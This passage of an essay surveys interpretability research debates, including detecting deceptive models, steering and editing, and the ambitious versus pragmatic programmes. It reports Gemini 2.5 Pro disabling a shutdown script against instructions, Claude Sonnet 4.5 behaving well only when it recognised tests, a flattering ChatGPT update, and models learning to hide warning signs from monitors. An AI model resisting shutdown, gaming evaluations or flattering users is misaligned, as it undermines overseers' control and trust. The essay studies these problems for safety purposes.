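Taken literally, though, the standard excludes things that people understand very well. The programmers who wrote an ordinary chess program know what every line of it does, but they still have to run it to find out its next move. If they could predict all its moves in their heads, they could play as well as it does. Prediction isn't sufficient for understanding either, because someone could predict everything a network will do by running an exact copy of it, and the copy wouldn't explain any of that behavior.

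A more reasonable test would ask for particular predictions, such as whether a model will look for a way around a restriction, and compare them with predictions made without the explanation. testingthewaters proposes a simple version of this test, checking whether you learn more about the model's behaviour from the explanation than from reading the prompt. Suppose people who see only the prompt predict correctly 80% of the time, and people who also have the explanation do so 84% of the time. The explanation has removed a fifth of the errors, but reporting only the 84% would make it look much better than it is.

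The result will also depend on the prompts. Researchers usually develop and test their explanations on text that resembles what the model normally reads, but a theory is most useful in unfamiliar cases. To test such a case, testingthewaters suggests inventing a random process with hidden states, showing the model a series of observations from it and asking for the next one. A description of a neuron based on ordinary web text can't cover a pattern that didn't exist until somebody wrote the prompt. Other suggested prompts use word-pieces known to provoke strange behaviour, or texts that developers gave special weight in training, such as the documents that set out how a model should behave.

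AI agents are harder to predict than chatbots because they act over many steps. If an explanation predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts 20 steps in a row correctly only 36% of the time. The agent's next step also depends on what a website shows it or how another agent replies, which a description of one network doesn't include.

The best reply is that nobody needs to predict everything. Engineers can predict whether a dam will hold without predicting where each drop of water behind it will go. Some predictions about networks have also come true in untried cases. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions let a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than any ordinary text did, and replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California led it to answer "Sacramento".

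Even with a full description of a network, we might not know how it would behave on every input. For a single model with a limited input, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, because anyone can run the model on a given input but there are too many inputs to try. An agent that can run programs without a time limit also faces us with a mathematical obstacle, since no general method can determine what every program will do.

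### Changing what the network does

In his essay calling for an AI version of a medical scan, Amodei also hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, including those that nobody has found yet. To do that, developers would need to change one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model, which they often can't do at present.

Knowledge editing adjusts some of a model's weights to change its answer to a factual question. Edited models often repeat the new fact but fail to apply its consequences. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still direct visitors to it on the Paris Métro. Edits can also change answers that the editor meant to leave alone, such as the location of the Louvre, and a long series of edits can damage a model's general abilities.

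A complete description of a network would show in advance which other answers depend on the weights being edited. It wouldn't always provide a way to change one answer without changing the others, and the editor would still have to decide how far the change should spread. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor has to decide whether the network should also say that Gustave Eiffel's company built it for an Italian exhibition.

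Steering, a gentler method, adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. A steering vector that works on one task often fails on related ones. One reason may be that a model uses one representation to answer questions about a language and another to write in it, so changing the first doesn't affect the second. The Jacobian lens experiment in which Claude named a French author but kept writing in Spanish suggests this explanation.

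Steering can also work well. Schut and colleagues used sets of 100 practice positions to find directions in AlphaZero's activations for known chess themes. Shifting the activations along a direction could improve AlphaZero's moves in positions with the same theme, and it helped more when the direction captured the theme more accurately.

Even a change that seems to work may not have done what the developer wanted. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. The models did worse on questions about it, so their test scores suggested that the training had worked. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the models' neurons with those of the originals, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

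### Finding deception and ruling it out

Developers also need to know when they have found everything that needs changing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards, because a clever enough model could say whatever people wanted to hear, but faking its internal workings seemed much harder. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a higher standard than interpretability, which also has deep problems.

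Researchers can find evidence that a model is deceptive, but they would struggle to prove that it isn't, because they might have missed something. Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough to be sure, or 99%, or 99.99%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

A search for deception that finds nothing still lowers the probability that a model is deceptive. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a tool detects 90% of the deceptive ones and never raises a false alarm. When the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to detect more than 99% of deceptive models. Measuring a rate that high would require many models already known to be deceptive. Researchers can make models deceptive on purpose, but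 those may differ from models that become deceptive on their own.

One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations capture perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address.

Nanda had a different worry, that the parts researchers think they understand may carry unnoticed information, for instance in the exact strengths of features. Many parts that make sense individually might also do something unexpected together. He allowed that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, but said his main concern was whether anyone could meet that definition in practice.

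A complete description of a network would leave no information hidden, but it would not show how the parts could combine unexpectedly unless somebody also worked out what they do together on every input that matters. The difficulty is partly mathematical, since checking every input can be infeasible even with full knowledge of the network. It is not specific to interpretability. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

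He also limits his pessimism to research by people. Large numbers of AIs doing research might make breakthroughs, or do work that is now far too laborious, such as inspecting every entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This is a good reason to hope for progress on the side effects of editing and steering, which look like problems that more work could solve. It is a weaker reason to hope that deception can be ruled out, because people would have to trust the AIs' work.

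### Deciding what the network should do

A complete description of Deep Patient would show exactly how much it relies on doctors' decisions to order tests. A hospital that wanted to catch diseases before any doctor suspected them would call this reliance a fault, but one that wanted to know how many tests to pay for next year might welcome it. Further measurement of the network would not settle the disagreement, because it comes from what each hospital wants the network to do.

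The word "robust" raises the same problem. When a network changes its answer on one of the adversarially altered CIFAR-10 pictures that also fooled people, somebody has to decide whether the change is a mistake. "Harmful" is even harder to apply, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a nurse or someone planning an attack.

If developers found a feature inside the model that becomes active when a request is harmful, that feature would reflect what the model's training text and trainers treated as harmful. Where they were wrong or disagreed, the feature would be wrong or muddled too.

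Nanda admits in a footnote that safety is hard to define. One of his working definitions depends on whether the model is knowingly taking high-stakes actions "against what we want". A perfect description of the network might settle whether the model knows what it is doing, but people would still have to specify what they want.

They also have to decide how sure they need to be. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this depends on values as well as evidence. When a mistake would do more damage, people should demand more testing of a model against the world and more openness about how it reaches its conclusions. A rough idea of how a network works is enough for most purposes if it sorts holiday photographs, but may not be if it diagnoses cancer.

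In the chess study, Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and AlphaZero is the better player. It is harder to judge what a chatbot should tell a frightened patient, because no comparable authority exists.

More computing power won't close this gap, because the problem is one of definition. But people can agree on many particular rules without agreeing on a general theory of harm, which is the best reply to the pessimist. Nearly everyone would accept that an assistant must not send its user's passwords to a stranger, and a tester can check whether it did. A good description of the network could also help people write better rules. For example, few hospitals would think to ask whether a disease predictor was copying their doctors' habits until somebody showed them that it might be.

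## Should researchers aim for complete understanding or for useful tools?

In 2025, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about how much of a network anyone needs to understand. They agree on most of the evidence about current methods and differ mainly on what to try next.

### The ambitious case

In the April 2025 essay that set Anthropic's goal for 2027, Amodei also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

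Part of his evidence was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help people who know there is a fault to look for, but it gives less evidence about how many faults the tools would help them find in a model nobody had tampered with.

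It is unclear how close Anthropic is to the 2027 goal, partly because the goal is hard to check. To show that a tool detects most problems, the company would need to know how many problems there are, including those the tool missed. Other goals are easier to judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dates for specific projects, and in October 2026 the company said it had finished one, on staging attacks against itself to find weaknesses, before the January 2027 deadline. Anthropic also says its early interpretability research mapped models' internal mechanisms, while it now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

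Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability. The company invests in interpretability startups and hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their assessments.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, argues for complete understanding. He compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess at the fault, or use a debugger to examine the program's inner state and notice that several of their assumptions are false. Gao thinks that understanding a network would help in the same way when its behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

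He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing which changes would break it than developers who know only that it works.

Gao has no precise definition of complete understanding, but he argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. Since every method scores zero on the strictest tests, researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter over time. He thinks incentives hinder this work, because a paper that explains a familiar behaviour more rigorously looks no more impressive than the one before it.

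One commenter asked what complete understanding would mean in practice. Nobody can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Given enough time, a person might still be able to answer any particular question about it. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which means accounting for all the details. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Even giving more reliable answers is difficult, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate.

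This is a strong objection to certainty, which Gao's programme doesn't require. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible and calls the programme a big bet with a big payoff. Another commenter supported the bet because training a model against its monitor can teach the model to hide warning signs. If developers understood what caused a sign inside the model, they might be able to correct the cause instead.

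### The pragmatic case

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains why it stopped. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%, and the true figure could be higher, since subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem. This method didn't require the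 researchers to explain how the model recognises a test. Nanda pointed out in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it had worked better than more complex methods.

The team now typically begins a project by choosing a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that gives a clear result. If the goal is to discover whether a future model has secret aims, the proxy might be to train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether researchers who haven't been told about it can find it. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince you that you were closer to the real goal.

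The team learned this by studying sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It improved the autoencoders' scores for reconstructing activations but couldn't tell how useful a better score was. It learned more from practical tasks, including that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody was looking for but usually aren't the best choice when researchers know what they want to find.

The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or shutting down, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers wrote in the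 prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test where every lie comes with that sentence, but it would miss a model that lies without writing it. The team therefore wants researchers to keep checking whether their proxy still tracks the real goal.

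One critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who consider only plans that should be useful within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. The team grants that this might be true, and wants some of the field to follow its curiosity. But it thinks too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether a line of work is making progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues that studying a model's insides takes extra effort, so if researchers judge it only by comparing its results with those of easier methods, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding.

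The strategy may suit Google DeepMind better than it suits others. One supporter noted that a large laboratory has the resources to take on a series of impressive tasks. But the team had already argued that simple methods can be even more useful to outsiders, who have less computing power.

### Starting from a higher level

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule of air. They describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers worked for months to find the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's behavior less well.

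Some researchers favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. To find a pattern for honesty, a researcher might record a model's activations while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If two neurons average 5 and 1 for honest answers and 2 and 3 for dishonest ones, the difference is (3, −2). Adding this difference to the model's activations may make it more honest, and measuring how strongly the pattern is present may help detect dishonesty.

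Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering himself, and reports using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attack and less able to use dangerous knowledge. The directions it uses, like other steering vectors, may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that reduces toxic language on a standard test but misses it in new slang or other languages.

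In practice, this programme is close to Google DeepMind's, whose main example also involved changing a single direction. But Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down research on mechanisms and plan as if it will fail, while Nanda's team says this research isn't useless and shouldn't stop.

### Starting from training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose studying training, the process that produces a network. They think researchers are beginning to find mathematical laws of training, and they call the emerging theory "learning mechanics".

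Theory has had a practical success with the learning rate, a setting that controls how far the weights move at each step of training. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a small model and use it on a large one, which saves a lot of computing.

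Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training can support interpretability the way physics supports biology. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and that each feature matters on only a small share of inputs. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. It might also give "feature" a precise mathematical definition and explain why particular circuits form.

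They acknowledge that such a theory would be too low-level to explain what a circuit means without help from interpretability. It would also mostly predict average behavior rather than the worst case, so it may be less useful against attackers, who look for exceptions.

An advantage of this proposal is that it can fail a clear test. A model's loss tends to fall according to a power law as developers use more computing to train it. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times the computing lowers the reducible part of the loss by 11%. With an exponent of −0.1, the reduction is 21%. Researchers find these exponents by training models and measuring the results, and no theory can yet predict them reliably in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues call such a prediction a decisive test of any theory of these laws and expect it to be possible within the next decade.

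### A field without a safety success story

Potts defends interpretability against people who dismiss it, but in August 2025 he admitted that he had no success story for AI safety. He could point to improvements in model design, though. For instance, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text) helped researchers design better models of another type.

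His example of a missed opportunity was an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* uses the same incident to argue for the field, because OpenAI's tests had given the company little insight into what it was changing inside the model.

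The incident shows why better tools would be useful, but not that interpretability can provide them. Goodfire, whose business is interpretability, also has a commercial interest in the optimistic reading. Potts wrote his essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, which makes his admission more credible. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 appeared the following month and is a good candidate for the success story he was missing, although it fixed a test of the model rather than the model itself.

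Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

### Six kinds of research

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations. The table gives their estimates of how soon each will have an effect and how well it would hold up against a deceptive model.

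| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with specific safety problems | Short | Medium |
| Ambitious | Give a complete causal account of a model | Long | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form during training | Long | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control what training will produce | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Medium | Low |
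| Automated | Use AI to analyse models on a large scale | Short | Low |

Gao's programme is ambitious and Nanda's is pragmatic. Hendrycks and Hiscott share many of the pragmatic camp's tools, while Simon and colleagues belong with researchers who study training. Amodei is harder to place because he wants a practical result, a scan that finds faults, but expects it to come from detailed knowledge of mechanisms.

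The ratings are judgements. The "high" for ambitious research describes what complete understanding would offer if someone achieved it. Existing explanations are less reliable. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of algebra. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found that both were incomplete.

Barez and colleagues write that incomplete explanations, the difficulty of studying large models and the unreliability of control are "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". But they also say that turning a network into a description people can understand may unavoidably lose information. Both statements can be true if the aim is an explanation good enough for a particular purpose. Their optimism therefore supports the pragmatic programme more than the hope of complete understanding.

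### The same choice in robustness

People who defend models against attack also have to choose between a demanding goal and a more manageable one. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2025 that research on attacks against language models needs simpler, more measurable objectives, much like the narrower problems that Rando and colleagues recommend. As with proxy tasks, the risk is that a defence gets better at the measured problem without improving at anything else.

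Others accept that every defence will sometimes fail and use several to limit the damage. Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. This approach therefore depends on defences that fail in different ways, as Anthropic's probe and filter tended to do.

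Barez and colleagues favour layered defences and would generally let developers release a model that meets rigorous practical standards, even if nobody fully understands it. Waiting for complete understanding would delay the benefits and reduce what developers learn from real use. They make exceptions for cases such as high-stakes uses.

A stricter policy would keep models out of dangerous uses until someone can guarantee their behaviour. Wiblin gives the example of AI that operates military equipment on its own, and says nobody can tell which models, if any, should have that authority. Such a policy makes sense where an army or a hospital decides how to use the model. It is less effective for a general chatbot, because users can make dangerous requests, and it is very hard to enforce on a model whose weights anyone can download.

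For downloadable models, removing dangerous material before training may offer more protection. Barez and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and others on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data filtered to remove information about biological threats. The models still resisted learning this information after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million word-pieces of relevant text. This is encouraging, but a more determined attacker might still succeed, and a model that can search the web may find the information there.

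### What would change people's minds

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, while Nanda's team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably look fairly similar. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. Repeated failures would strengthen Gao's case for deeper understanding.

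Results could also change what people think of ambitious research. Nanda's team says it would welcome a complicated method that was shown to work on an important task. Gao's proposed goal is to fully explain GPT-1. Achieving it would be good evidence that his programme can succeed beyond toy networks, but not that it would work on today's largest models. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the amount of attention the field gets to depend on its track record.

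Sparse autoencoders have moved researchers' views in different directions. Charbel-Raphaël, who wrote the critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, later came to see the field as more feasible, mainly because of autoencoders. Nanda's team became less hopeful about autoencoders after working on them. Both could be right, since a tool can be evidence that progress is possible without justifying the amount of work going into it.

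Other disagreements depend on how soon people expect dangerous AI. Suppose two people agree that ambitious research has a 20% chance of succeeding within ten years. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years may prefer tools that work now, while someone who expects it in twenty may prefer the ambitious research. Nanda's team bases its argument partly on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon. One of Gao's supporters replies that AI could do much of the research, which would speed up ambitious work too.

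People also want different things from the research. Nanda's team judges its work by whether it helps advanced AI go well. Simon and colleagues also hope to learn about intelligence in general, and Potts wants the field to become less focused on safety. The same result may therefore disappoint some of them and satisfy others.

Finally, people disagree about how much risk to accept. Two people might agree that a model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster. One might release it because of the diseases it could help to cure, and the other might refuse. Better evidence could raise or lower the 1%, but they would still have to decide how to weigh the disaster against the cures.
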